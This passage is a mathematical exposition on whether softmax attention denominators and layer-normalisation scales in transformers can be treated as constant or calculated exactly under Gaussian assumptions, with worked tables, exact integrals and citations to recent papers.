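Real logits are not independent, since the same query multiplies every key. Suppose every pair of logits has correlation $r \geq 0$. Each logit is then the sum of a shift common to all of them, with variance $r\sigma^2$, and a part of its own, with variance $(1-r)\sigma^2$. The shift cancels from the attention weights, and without it the relative variance of the denominator is

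$$\frac{e^{(1-r)\sigma^2} - 1}{n}.$$

For $\sigma = 3$ and $r = 0.9$, the standard deviation of the raw denominator is about 57 times its mean, and adding tokens barely reduces this ratio. Once the shift common to all the logits is removed, the standard deviation is 3.8% of the mean for 1,024 tokens. So it makes sense to subtract a reference, such as the average logit, before asking whether the denominator is constant.

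### The random-energy transition

The average of $e^{s}$ weights each logit by its exponential. For a Gaussian, this moves the centre of the distribution up by $\sigma^2$, or $\sigma$ standard deviations. The average denominator therefore comes mostly from tokens whose logits lie about $\sigma$ standard deviations above the mean. But the largest of $n$ independent Gaussians lies only about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the mean when $n$ is large. Once $\sigma$ exceeds

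$$\sigma_c = \sqrt{2 \log n},$$

the tokens that make up most of the average are usually absent. The denominator is then typically far below its average, and a few tokens dominate the sum. For 1,024 tokens, $\sigma_c$ is 3.72.

The variance of $Z$ stops describing a typical fluctuation at a smaller $\sigma$. It comes from squared exponentials, which depend mostly on tokens with logits about $2\sigma$ standard deviations above the mean, and a typical draw has no such tokens once $\sigma$ exceeds $\sigma_c/2$ (1.86 here). Beyond that point the formula for the relative variance is still exact, but much of its value comes from rare draws with enormous denominators.

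The table shows the change for 1,024 tokens. The last column is the average of $\sum_i a_i^2$, which equals $1/k$ when $k$ tokens share the attention equally.

| $\sigma$ | Expected number of tokens more than $\sigma$ standard deviations above the mean | Relative standard deviation of $Z$ | Average sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | 4.1% | 0.003 |
| 2 | 23 | 23% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 281% | 0.13 |
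| 4 | 0.03 | 9,300% | 0.27 |

Physicists know this transition from the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced in 1981. In this model, each state of a system has a random Gaussian energy, and the probabilities of the states are a softmax of their energies. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, apply the model to transformers with random initial weights, treating each row of attention weights as one such system. They find that, in the limit of infinitely long sequences, the average sum of squared weights is 0 below the critical spread and $1 - \sigma_c/\sigma$ above it. Their derivation uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics.

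The analysis also allows for correlated logits. If the tokens have average squared norm $q$ and average overlap $p$ with one another, the variance of each logit is proportional to $q^2$. Part of this variance, proportional to $qp$, comes from a shift shared by all the logits, so only the remainder, proportional to $q(q - p)$, affects the transition.

At realistic sequence lengths, the transition is gradual. With 1,024 tokens and $\sigma = 4$, the limiting formula gives 0.07 for the sum of squared weights, but the exact value is 0.27. At $\sigma = 3$, the formula gives 0 and the exact value is 0.13. Giorlandino and Goldt saw similar discrepancies in their simulations and attribute them to the central limit theorem breaking down at half the critical spread.

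Networks usually start far below the transition. In the 60-layer models that Giorlandino and Goldt trained on children's stories, the standard initialisation made the spread of the logits about one seventieth of the critical value. At that spread, the denominator and the numerators are all nearly constant. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, therefore sets every attention weight to $1/n$. The theory predicted how gradients grow through a 128-block image transformer, usually to within a factor of 1.25 in the middle and deep blocks. This tested only gradient sizes at initialisation, and attention that stayed uniform after training would be of little use to a model.

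### Matching a lognormal to the sum

A better approximation than a constant is to let $Z$ vary but give it a simple distribution. The Fenton–Wilkinson method treats the sum of lognormals as a single lognormal with the correct mean and variance. If $\log Z$ is Gaussian with mean $M$ and variance $V$, then $E[Z] = e^{M + V/2}$ and the relative variance of $Z$ is $e^V - 1$. Solving these gives

$$V = \log\!\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{E[Z]^2}\right), \qquad M = \log E[Z] - \tfrac12 V.$$

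The exact lognormal formulas supply $E[Z]$ and $\mathrm{Var}(Z)$ even for correlated logits. Applied to the competitors of token $i$, the method gives the mean and variance of their log-sum-exp $L_i$, which the single-competitor formula needs. That formula also needs the covariance of $L_i$ with $s_i$. Treating the two as jointly Gaussian and applying Stein's lemma to both sides of $e^{L_i} = \sum_{j \neq i} e^{s_j}$ gives

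$$\mathrm{Cov}(s_i, L_i) \approx \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{E[e^{s_j}]}{\sum_{k \neq i} E[e^{s_k}]}\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_i, s_j).$$

The next table compares estimates of the average log-sum-exp for 1,024 independent logits with mean 0. Numerical integration gives the exact values.

| $\sigma$ | Exact | Constant denominator | Fenton–Wilkinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43 | 7.43 | 7.43 |
| 2 | 8.91 | 8.93 | 8.91 |
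| 3 | 11.21 | 11.43 | 10.34 |
| 4 | 13.99 | 14.93 | 10.40 |

Lognormal matching is more accurate than the constant at $\sigma = 2$ but much less accurate at $\sigma = 3$. It uses the variance of $Z$, which at $\sigma = 3$ comes mostly from rare draws, so it overestimates how much a typical denominator varies. At $\sigma = 4$ its estimate is too low to be possible, because a log-sum-exp always exceeds the largest logit, which averages about 13.0.

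Attention weights show the same pattern. Suppose that, at $\sigma = 3$, one token has a fixed logit whose exponential equals the average sum of the exponentials for the other 1,024 tokens. Treating that sum as constant gives the token a weight of 0.50. Its true average weight is 0.55, and lognormal matching followed by the probit formula gives 0.69. It is sensible to use lognormal matching only when $\sigma$ is below $\sigma_c/2$ or not far above it.

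### Longer contexts do not always help

The relative variance falls as $1/n$ only if the spread of the logits, $\sigma$, stays fixed as the text gets longer. In some models, engineers deliberately increase the spread by multiplying the logits by a factor $\beta_n$ that grows with the number of tokens, because with a fixed spread, attention over a long text becomes too even to pick out the relevant tokens. If the spread grows as $\sigma = c\sqrt{\log n}$, the relative variance is about $n^{c^2 - 1}$, which shrinks only when $c$ is below 1. If $\sigma$ grows faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$, a long enough text will cross the transition.

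Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, study a factor of $\beta_n = \gamma \log n$, which the Qwen language models use in a similar form. In their simplest model all tokens have the same length, any two of them have cosine $\rho$, and each token's logit with itself is $\beta_n$. The denominator is then

$$Z = n^{\gamma} + (n-1)\,n^{\gamma\rho}.$$

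When $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, the second term dominates and each token attends almost evenly to all the others. Above that value, the first term dominates and each token attends only to itself. At the boundary, the two terms are about equal. The denominator is predictable in all three cases, but treating it as constant is useful mainly below the boundary. Above the boundary, the denominator nearly equals one token's numerator, so the weight can exceed 1 unless the two vary together.

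The critical factor here is of order $\log n$, while for independent Gaussian logits of fixed variance it is of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. Chen and colleagues trace the difference to the gaps between the highest logits, which shrink like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$ for Gaussian logits but stay fixed in their model as $n$ grows. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead draw keys at random from a sphere in $d$ dimensions. As the text grows, more keys land very close to the query, and the critical factor is of order $n^{2/(d-1)}$. At this scale a finite number of nearby keys share the attention in random proportions, so the denominator does not converge to a constant. The theorem holds $d$ fixed as $n$ goes to infinity, so it is most relevant when the keys effectively occupy few dimensions.

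So the standard deviation of the logits is not enough to decide the matter, because their highest values are what count. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, give a test that works for any list of logits. Let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens whose logits lie within $t$ of the largest, including the largest itself, and let

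$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\log N(t)}{t}.$$

Their proof implies that the top token's weight is at least $1 - \Lambda$. With $\Lambda = 0.2$, for instance, the top token has at least 80% of the attention, so the denominator is mostly one term and shouldn't be treated as an average over many.

They also looked for the best growth rate in trained models, writing the factor as a constant times $(\log n)^{\xi}$. Qwen-7B-Chat predicted text beyond its training length best when $\xi$ was between 2 and 2.5. In a 124-million-parameter model that learned a separate factor for each position, the fitted $\xi$ was 0.4 to 0.5. These results measure different things, but they don't support a single growth rate for all transformers.

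### Infinitely many Gaussian keys

There is one case in which a constant denominator is exactly right. Fix the query $q$, draw infinitely many independent keys from a Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and let the values equal the keys. Absorb the factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ into the query, so that the logits are $q \cdot k$. Attention then returns

$$m + \Sigma q.$$

The proof completes the square. Up to a constant, the density of a key is $\exp(-\tfrac12 (k-m)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(k-m))$. Multiplying it by $e^{q \cdot k}$ gives

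$$e^{\,q \cdot m + \frac12 q^{\top}\Sigma q}\; \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12 (k - m - \Sigma q)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(k - m - \Sigma q)\Big).$$

This is a Gaussian with the same covariance but mean $m + \Sigma q$, multiplied by a factor that does not depend on $k$. By the law of large numbers, the denominator divided by $n$ tends to that factor, and the numerator divided by $n$ tends to the factor times $m + \Sigma q$, so their ratio tends to $m + \Sigma q$. The denominator is constant here only for a given query. The factor changes with the query, but it cancels from the output.

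Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, state the result with separate query, key and value matrices and credit it to *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025). Because the output is linear in the query, Gaussian queries produce Gaussian outputs, so Gaussian closure is exact at this layer. Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, use this to follow a stack of attention layers with only matrix products. Their network has no activation functions between the layers. Activation functions would make the tokens non-Gaussian.

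For a finite number of keys, Stein's lemma gives the exact average over random keys:

$$E[\text{output}] = m + \Big(1 - E\Big[\sum_i a_i^2\Big]\Big)\,\Sigma q.$$

With a finite number of keys, the query pulls the output in the same direction as in the limit, but less strongly. The spread of the logits is $\sigma = \sqrt{q^{\top}\Sigma q}$. In the first table, 1,024 keys give 99.7% of the limiting pull at $\sigma = 1$, 97% at $\sigma = 2$, 87% at $\sigma = 3$ and 73% at $\sigma = 4$. A constant denominator gives the full limiting pull at every $\sigma$.

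The Gaussian limit also removes much of what attention is for. A linear map can't pick out one group of tokens for one query and a different group for another. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, restore this ability by drawing the tokens from several Gaussian clusters. The same calculation shows how. If cluster $c$ contains a share $\pi_c$ of the keys and has mean $m_c$, and all clusters have covariance $\Sigma$, the output is

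$$\Sigma q + \sum_c w_c\, m_c, \qquad w_c = \frac{\pi_c\, e^{q \cdot m_c}}{\sum_b \pi_b\, e^{q \cdot m_b}}.$$

The weights $w_c$ are a softmax over clusters instead of tokens. They are constant for a fixed query, but when the query varies, we have to average a softmax again, though with far fewer terms.

### Guarantees for finite prompts

Several theorems bound the distance between attention over $n$ random tokens and its limit. Boursier and Boyer prove that the expected squared error is at most a constant times

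$$\tau^6\,\frac{\log n}{n^{\,b/\tau^2}},$$

where $\tau$ measures the spread of the tokens and $b$ depends on the dimension and the weight matrices. Doubling the spread divides the exponent by four. The slow rate comes from the exponentials, which can occasionally be huge. The proof treats those cases separately, using the fact that an average of the values can never be larger than the largest value.

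*Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues, 2025) proves the faster rate $1/\sqrt{n}$, uniformly over all queries up to a given size. However, the bound contains a factor $e^{8\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ limits the spread of the logits for those queries. This factor is about 3,000 at $\sigma = 1$ and $8 \times 10^{13}$ at $\sigma = 2$, so the bound is too loose to be useful at practical lengths unless the logits vary very little. The paper also proves a rate of $n^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ below one half and a milder constant, for moments of the layer's output, such as its mean. This rate slows to $1/\sqrt{\log n}$ as attention approaches the limit where the highest logit gets all the weight.

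The constants in both theorems are worst cases, and the exact calculation above shows how pessimistic they can be. The bound in *Attention-based PCA* (Maulen-Soto and Boyer, 2026) is an even clearer example. It covers the realistic case in which the query is one of the tokens in the prompt. At the parameters optimal for the paper's task in the limit, a typical query gives logits with standard deviation 1, and the bound on the squared error falls as $n^{-1/145}$, up to logarithmic factors. A million tokens reduce this factor by only 9%, but with the same logit standard deviation, about a thousand tokens bring the average output within 0.3% of the limiting pull.

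Bohbot and colleagues found that convergence on real text is indeed slower than $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the language models BERT and BigBird. In a BigBird classifier of scientific papers, they also replaced full attention with attention over a random sample of keys for each query. Sampling a quarter of the keys recovered most of the accuracy, and sampling half added little more. Heads with larger logits needed more keys.

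### Many tokens and wide layers

The infinite-width limit of Sakai and colleagues differs from the Gaussian-key limit in which quantity goes to infinity. They take the dimension of the vectors to infinity and keep the number of tokens fixed, so the logits and the denominator stay random. This is why they find that the output is Gaussian only conditional on the logits.

In the simplest case, a coordinate of the values has variance 1 and is independent of the logits and across tokens. Given the logits, the output is Gaussian with variance $\sum_i a_i^2$. With many tokens and a small logit spread, this sum barely changes with the logits, so the output is nearly Gaussian even without conditioning on them. Width alone therefore does not justify treating the denominator as a constant.

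### Denominators in GPT-2 Small

Trained heads can have stable denominators even though their tokens are neither Gaussian nor independent. An online study of GPT-2 Small examined six first-layer heads that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on which words they attend to.

The author first separated the effect of a token's position from that of its content. LayerNorm mixes the two, so the separation requires approximate keys. With them, each exponential is a product of a positional factor and a content factor, and the attention weight on token $i$ becomes

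$$a_i \approx \frac{p_i\, c_i}{\sum_j p_j\, c_j}.$$

The positional factors $p_i$ add up to 1. If the content factors $c_i$ are independent draws from one distribution, the relative variance of the denominator is the relative variance of a single $c_i$ times $\sum_i p_i^2$. Both quantities in this product are small when the head has a wide positional pattern and depends only weakly on content.

The author then measured the denominators on web text and well-known books. For many of the heads, the denominator drifted downwards with position in the text, in the same way for every input, but was otherwise fairly stable. The denominators of heads 6 and 8 were the least stable because they depend on the fluctuating number of nearby keywords. They were still much steadier than those of heads that attend only to the last few tokens.

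The study reports a typical total variation distance of about 0.05 between the true attention pattern and the approximate one, so about 5% of the attention goes to different tokens. This figure measures the error from approximating the keys. The approximate pattern still has its own denominator for each input, so the 0.05 does not include the error from holding it constant.

The author froze the denominators at values computed from a single calibration text, with "the" as the query token. The combined output of the six heads is then a weighted sum, with one term for each earlier token, that summarises which words have appeared recently. From this sum and the model's weights, the author could calculate how strongly any word would push each of the 3,072 neurons in the first layer. About 100 neurons responded strongly to some word. One of them distinguishes Commonwealth from American spelling,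 and such neurons also fired on texts unrelated to the calibration text. This supports using frozen denominators to find what a neuron responds to, which requires less accuracy than estimating its average output.

The author concluded that the weights alone were not enough to estimate the denominator. Even when the denominator is stable, its value depends on which words are common in the surrounding text. One calibration text was enough to supply that information. A calculation without sampling would need to get it from a description of the input distribution, including how often each word occurs.

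## Which averages through layer normalisation can be calculated exactly?

Like softmax, layer normalisation divides by a random quantity, but its average output is far easier to calculate for Gaussian inputs because the divisor is the square root of a sum of squares. The exact mean of every output is a one-dimensional integral, whatever the covariance of the input. If the input varies equally in all directions, the mean has a closed formula. These results are hard to apply in a transformer because the activations are not exactly Gaussian and their covariance matrices are very large.

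### One divisor for every coordinate

Without $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$, RMSNorm is

$$y = \sqrt{D}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert},$$

where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of the vector $x$. The squares of the outputs always add up to $D$, so the outputs depend on each other even if the inputs are independent. With two coordinates, $y_1^2$ determines $y_2^2$ completely.

The mean of a linear layer's input determines the mean of its output, but for RMSNorm even the input's mean and covariance together do not. With a single coordinate, RMSNorm returns the sign of $x$. If $x$ is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, the average sign is 0.683. If $x$ is instead 3 with probability 0.2 and 0.5 otherwise, the mean and variance are still 1, but the average sign is 1 because $x$ is always positive. Because $x/\lVert x\rVert$ is not a polynomial, for any finite list of moments there are two input distributions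 that agree on the whole list but have different average outputs.

An exact calculation therefore has to assume the shape of the distribution, and Gaussian closure supplies one.

### Equal noise in every direction

Statisticians call the distribution of $x/\lVert x\rVert$ for Gaussian $x$ the projected normal distribution. It also interests neuroscientists, who model the response of a neuron as its input divided by the total activity of a group. Herrera-Esposito and Burge (2025), in *Projected Normal Distribution*, derive its exact mean when the covariance is $\sigma^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix:

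$$E\!\left[\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\right] = \frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{D+1}{2}\right)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{D}{2}+1\right)}\;{}_1F_1\!\left(\frac12;\,\frac{D}{2}+1;\,-\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) m.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and ${}_1F_1$ is the confluent hypergeometric function, a power series available in standard numerical software:

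$${}_1F_1(a;b;z) = 1 + \frac{a}{b}\,z + \frac{a(a+1)}{b(b+1)}\,\frac{z^2}{2!} + \cdots$$

When $D = 1$, the formula should give the average sign of $x$. The series is then that of the error function, so the right-hand side becomes $\mathrm{erf}\big(m/(\sigma\sqrt2)\big)$, which is the probability that the Gaussian $x$ is positive minus the probability that it is negative. At $m = \sigma = 1$ it equals 0.683, as above.

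If every entry of $m$ equals $\sigma$, the mean network returns 1 for every coordinate. The exact average is 0.683 for $D = 1$, 0.710 for $D = 2$ and 0.714 for $D = 3$, and tends to 0.707 as $D$ grows. The mean network's output is about 40% too high because noise lengthens the vector and so increases the divisor.

A constant divisor gives the limit of 0.707. Theories of wide networks with random weights rely on this limit. In *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025), LayerNorm's mean and standard deviation converge to fixed values as the width goes to infinity. Giorlandino and Goldt likewise treat LayerNorm as a rescaling that sets the average squared norm to 1.

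### Any Gaussian input

The average output points along $m$ if the noise is equal in all directions or $m$ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, but generally not otherwise. *On parameter estimation for N(μ,σ²I₃) based on projected data into 𝕊²* (2024) makes the same point about a related average, measured along the surface of the sphere. Herrera-Esposito and Burge report that no closed formula is known for a general covariance, but the average can be calculated with a single integral.

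The derivation starts from an identity for the square root. For any positive $q$,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^\infty t^{-1/2}\,e^{-tq}\,dt,$$

as the substitution $u = tq$ confirms. Setting $q = \lVert x\rVert^2$ and averaging over $x$ leaves us with $E[x\,e^{-t\lVert x\rVert^2}]$. The Gaussian density is the exponential of a quadratic function of $x$, and so is $e^{-t\lVert x\rVert^2}$. Their product is therefore another Gaussian, multiplied by a factor that does not depend on $x$. Completing the square gives its mean, its covariance and the factor:

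$$m_t = (I + 2t\Sigma)^{-1} m, \qquad \Sigma_t = (I+2t\Sigma)^{-1}\Sigma,$$

$$w(t) = \det(I+2t\Sigma)^{-1/2}\,\exp\!\big(-t\,m^{\top}(I+2t\Sigma)^{-1}m\big).$$

Hence $E[x\,e^{-t\lVert x\rVert^2}] = w(t)\,m_t$, and

$$E\!\left[\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\right] = \frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^\infty t^{-1/2}\,w(t)\,(I+2t\Sigma)^{-1}m\;dt.$$

The average over $D$ random coordinates has become an integral over the single variable $t$. If $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$, substituting $u^2 = 2t\sigma^2/(1+2t\sigma^2)$ turns it into

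$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{m}{\sigma}\int_0^1 (1-u^2)^{(D-1)/2}\,e^{-\lVert m\rVert^2u^2/(2\sigma^2)}\,du,$$

which is the hypergeometric formula in another form.

For example, suppose RMSNorm receives two independent Gaussian inputs with mean 1 and variances 4 and 1. The mean network gives (1, 1). After the substitution $2t = \tan^2\theta$, the trapezoid rule gives (0.460, 0.619) with four evaluations of the integrand and (0.459, 0.618) with eight, which is correct to three decimal places. The noisier coordinate shrinks more, so the average output points about 8 degrees away from $m$.

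Herrera-Esposito and Burge use a second-order Taylor expansion instead. They tested it on random means and covariances in 3 to 48 dimensions, with a million samples for each as the reference. In most settings the median squared error was below 1% of the squared length of the true mean, which is an error below 10% of its length, and it fell as the dimension grew. In the two-coordinate example, the expansion gives about (−0.07, 0.75), so the first coordinate has the wrong sign. This case is harder than most in their tests because the total variance is 2.5 times the squared length of the mean, whereas in their tests the total variance was on average no larger than the squared length.

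### Centring, the small constant and the covariance

The centring step in LayerNorm multiplies $x$ by the matrix $C = I - \frac1D \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. This step is linear, so the centred vector is Gaussian with mean $Cm$ and covariance $C\Sigma C$, which replace $m$ and $\Sigma$ in the integral. Centring removes one direction, so $C\Sigma C$ has no inverse, but the formula never inverts the covariance itself.

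The constant $\epsilon$ adds $D\epsilon$ to the squared length, which multiplies the integrand by $e^{-tD\epsilon}$. The trained vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ act linearly afterwards. For LayerNorm with all its parts, the exact mean is therefore

$$E[y_i] = \beta_i + \gamma_i\sqrt{\frac{D}{\pi}}\int_0^\infty t^{-1/2}\,e^{-tD\epsilon}\,w(t)\,(m_t)_i\,dt,$$

with $m_t$ and $w(t)$ computed from $Cm$ and $C\Sigma C$.

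The next layer also needs the covariance of the outputs. For this we use $1/q = \int_0^\infty e^{-tq}\,dt$, which gives

$$E\!\left[\frac{x x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right] = \int_0^\infty w(t)\,\big(\Sigma_t + m_t m_t^{\top}\big)\,dt.$$

In the two-coordinate example, the outputs have variances of 0.99 and 0.42 and a correlation of about −0.15, although the inputs were independent.

Each entry of this matrix is the average of a ratio of quadratic forms, which are expressions of the type $x^{\top}Ax$. Many test statistics are also ratios of this kind. *Quadratic Forms in Gaussian Random Variables Theoretical Results and Applications* (Ahmed, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) reviews what is known about them. The moments of a single quadratic form have closed formulas, but those of a ratio generally do not, and some do not exist. For instance, the ratio of two independent standard Gaussians has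 no finite mean. Normalisation avoids this problem because no output can exceed $\sqrt D$ in size before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are applied. For moments that do exist, the review gives a one-dimensional integral due to Magnus and extended by Bao and Kan. The formula above is a case of this integral.

The main alternative to the integral is an infinite series. *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures* (Watanabe, 2023) uses such series, including some with square roots, to calculate how readily a population's traits respond to selection in a random direction. Most of the series converged in reasonable time for up to 200 traits. However, their computing time tended to grow faster with the number of traits than sampling time did, and the series for one measure did not converge within the available memory in some large or strongly correlated cases. A transformer's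 vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so the integral looks like the better choice for them.

*A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) applies the same identity to neural networks. Batch normalisation divides one neuron's values by their standard deviation across a batch of $B$ inputs. Widening the network does not make this divisor constant, because $B$ stays the same, so the theory requires averages over $B$ correlated Gaussians with mean zero. The identity reduces these to a single integral. The theorem also covers a ReLU after the normalisation. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for positive $c$, the divisor can move outside the ReLU, which then acts on an ordinary Gaussian.

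This extends to transformer layers in which a linear layer stands between the normalisation and the ReLU, provided neither $\beta$ nor the linear layer adds a constant. The average after all three steps is still one integral, so no Gaussian approximation is needed between them. The same method does not work for smooth activation functions such as the GELU.

### The same step for softmax

Softmax divides by $Z$ itself, so the corresponding identity is $1/Z = \int_0^\infty e^{-tZ}dt$, and

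$$E[a_i] = \int_0^\infty E\big[e^{s_i}\,e^{-tZ}\big]\,dt.$$

Completing the square replaces the factor $e^{s_i}$ with the constant $E[e^{s_i}]$ and raises the mean of each logit $s_j$ by $\mathrm{Cov}(s_i, s_j)$. This leaves the average of $e^{-tZ}$ under the new means, which, as a function of $t$, is the Laplace transform of a sum of lognormals.

The method fails for softmax because the exponent $-t\sum_j e^{s_j}$ is not quadratic, so multiplying its exponential by the Gaussian density does not give another Gaussian. For RMSNorm it does, because the exponent $-t\lVert x\rVert^2$ is quadratic. *Approximating the Laplace transform of the sum of dependent lognormals* (Laub, Asmussen and colleagues, 2015) confirms that the softmax transform has no closed form and writes it as an integral over all $n$ logits. The identity therefore adds the variable $t$ without removing any of the logits from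 the integral.

Laub and colleagues approximate the transform by expanding the exponent to second order around the point where the integrand peaks. This gives an explicit formula multiplied by a correction factor, which tends to 1 as $t$ grows. But the method requires finding the peak separately for each $t$, and Laub and colleagues estimate the correction factor mainly by sampling.

For independent logits, the transform is a product of $n$ one-dimensional integrals, so the exact average weight can feasibly be calculated. This does not work for correlated logits. If the keys are fixed and only the query varies, the integral is over the query's coordinates, and a typical attention head has 64 or more of them.

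### The cost of a full covariance

The formula for RMSNorm contains a matrix inverse and a determinant for every value of $t$, but all of them can be computed from one eigendecomposition of $\Sigma$. In the eigenvector basis, the matrix $I + 2t\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries $1 + 2t\lambda_j$, where the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. Each value of $t$ then takes only a few operations per coordinate.

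For $D = 4096$, the eigendecomposition takes on the order of $D^3$, or 70 billion, operations. Evaluating the integrand at 100 points takes a few million operations for the mean and a few billion for the covariance. The normalisation layer is therefore no more of a bottleneck than the linear layers, where computing $W\Sigma W^{\top}$ also takes on the order of $D^3$ operations. In the networks that Wu and colleagues study, carrying a full covariance takes about as much computation as running the network on one sample for each neuron in a layer.

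Memory is a more serious limit. The 1,000-fold increase estimated by Wieczorek and colleagues covers only the covariances within each token. Attention also requires the covariances between tokens, and including them raises the increase to about 100,000-fold.

Keeping only variances removes both problems. RMSNorm then needs no eigendecomposition, and the centring in LayerNorm adds only a simple correction to a diagonal matrix. The integral would need little enough computation for a variance-only method to use it, but Wieczorek and colleagues use a simpler rule that replaces the squared scale with its average.

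An exact integral can still give a wrong answer if it uses the wrong covariance. For Gaussian $x$ with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the variance of $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2) + 4m^{\top}\Sigma m$, where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Suppose $x$ has 768 coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The standard deviation of the squared length is 5% of its mean if the coordinates are independent, and 141% if they are all copies of one variable. A calculation that ignores the covariances between coordinates gives 5% in both cases.

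Some trained models are closer to the second case. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two directions account for 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations. In models whose activations grow gradually, hundreds of directions are needed to account for the same share at every depth.

### Activations that are not Gaussian

How far activations depart from a Gaussian varies from layer to layer. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this in protein language models using excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and positive when extreme values are more common. The paper's formula also assumes Gaussian activations, but it predicts something other than normalised averages. Its predictions were accurate to within 1% in layers with excess kurtosis near zero and 5 to 9%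 too high in layers with excess kurtosis above 0.5.

Large language models can contain much more extreme values. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that the largest activations were around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that two coordinates of the first token exceed 1,000 in Qwen3-235B. It argues that such outliers mainly serve to change the normaliser scale, since one huge coordinate shrinks all the others. In models that depend on this effect, the trained weight $\gamma_i$ for an outlier coordinate can be as low as 0.006, so the coordinate itself almost disappears after normalisation.

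Outliers cause error when they appear on only some inputs. An outlier with the same value on every input causes none, because it only affects the mean. Suppose RMSNorm receives 1,000 coordinates, of which 999 always equal 1 and the last is 100 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest. An ordinary coordinate comes out as 1.00 without the outlier and 0.30 with it, so its true average is 0.93. Gaussian closure treats the last coordinate as a Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 30. The exact integral then gives 0.79, which is 15% too low. The mean network gives 0.95, which is much closer.

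A more accurate description of the input would fix this. If we split the inputs into those with the outlier and those without it, each group is Gaussian (here with zero variance), and averaging the two exact results gives 0.93. This requires knowing when the outlier appears, and the number of groups doubles with each coordinate that switches on and off independently.

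## How large is the error when the normaliser scale is treated as constant?

If the normaliser scale were the same for every input, LayerNorm and RMSNorm would be linear, and we could compute their average outputs without an integral. For a vector of 768 independent Gaussian coordinates with mean zero, a well-chosen constant approximates the average of 1/scale with an error of about 0.1%. The error grows when a few coordinates account for most of the variance. When some inputs have much larger norms than others, as in many large language models, the estimated average output can point in a completely different direction from the true one.

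### Choosing the constant

Suppose the input $x$ has mean $m$ and independent coordinates with variances $v_i$, whose average is $\bar v$. One possible constant is $s(m)$, the scale of the mean input. Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, treat layer normalisation as a linear transformation in this way. Since dividing by a constant is linear, the average output is

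$$E[y_i] \approx \beta_i + \gamma_i\,\frac{m_i - \bar m}{s(m)},$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of the entries of $m$. This is exactly what LayerNorm returns for the input $m$, so the estimate equals the mean network's output however noisy the input is.

Noise usually makes the coordinates of a vector more spread out, so $s(m)$ tends to be too small. Wieczorek and colleagues use the root of the expected squared scale instead, $s_{\mathrm{rms}} = \sqrt{E[s^2]}$. To calculate it, start with one centred coordinate, $x_i - \bar x$. Its mean is $m_i - \bar m$. Because $\bar x$ contains $x_i$ with weight $1/D$, its variance is

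$$\Big(1 - \frac1D\Big)^2 v_i + \frac{1}{D^2}\sum_{j\neq i} v_j = \Big(1 - \frac2D\Big) v_i + \frac{\bar v}{D}.$$

The average of a square is the squared mean plus the variance. Averaging over the $D$ coordinates turns the squared means (with $\epsilon$ added) into $s^2(m)$ and the variances into $(1 - 2/D)\,\bar v + \bar v/D$, so

$$E[s^2] = s^2(m) + \Big(1 - \frac1D\Big)\bar v.$$

If the coordinates are correlated, the last term becomes $\bar v - \mathrm{Var}(\bar x)$, because LayerNorm removes any shift they all share. For RMSNorm, the expected squared scale is $r^2(m) + \bar v$ for any covariance and any distribution, so a calculation that tracks only variances is exact at this step.

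$s_{\mathrm{rms}}$ is preferable because dividing by it gives the correct average for the sum of the squared outputs, which is always $D$ if we ignore $\epsilon$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Dividing by $s(m)$ makes this average too large by the factor $E[s^2]/s^2(m)$, so both the means and the variances of the outputs tend to be too large.

But $s_{\mathrm{rms}}$ isn't always better. Suppose the input always points in the same direction and only its length varies, with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean. Normalisation removes the length, so the true output never changes. $s(m)$ gives exactly the right average, while $s_{\mathrm{rms}}$ gives one that is 2% too low. With either constant, the length of the approximate output still varies by 20%.

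### What a constant leaves out

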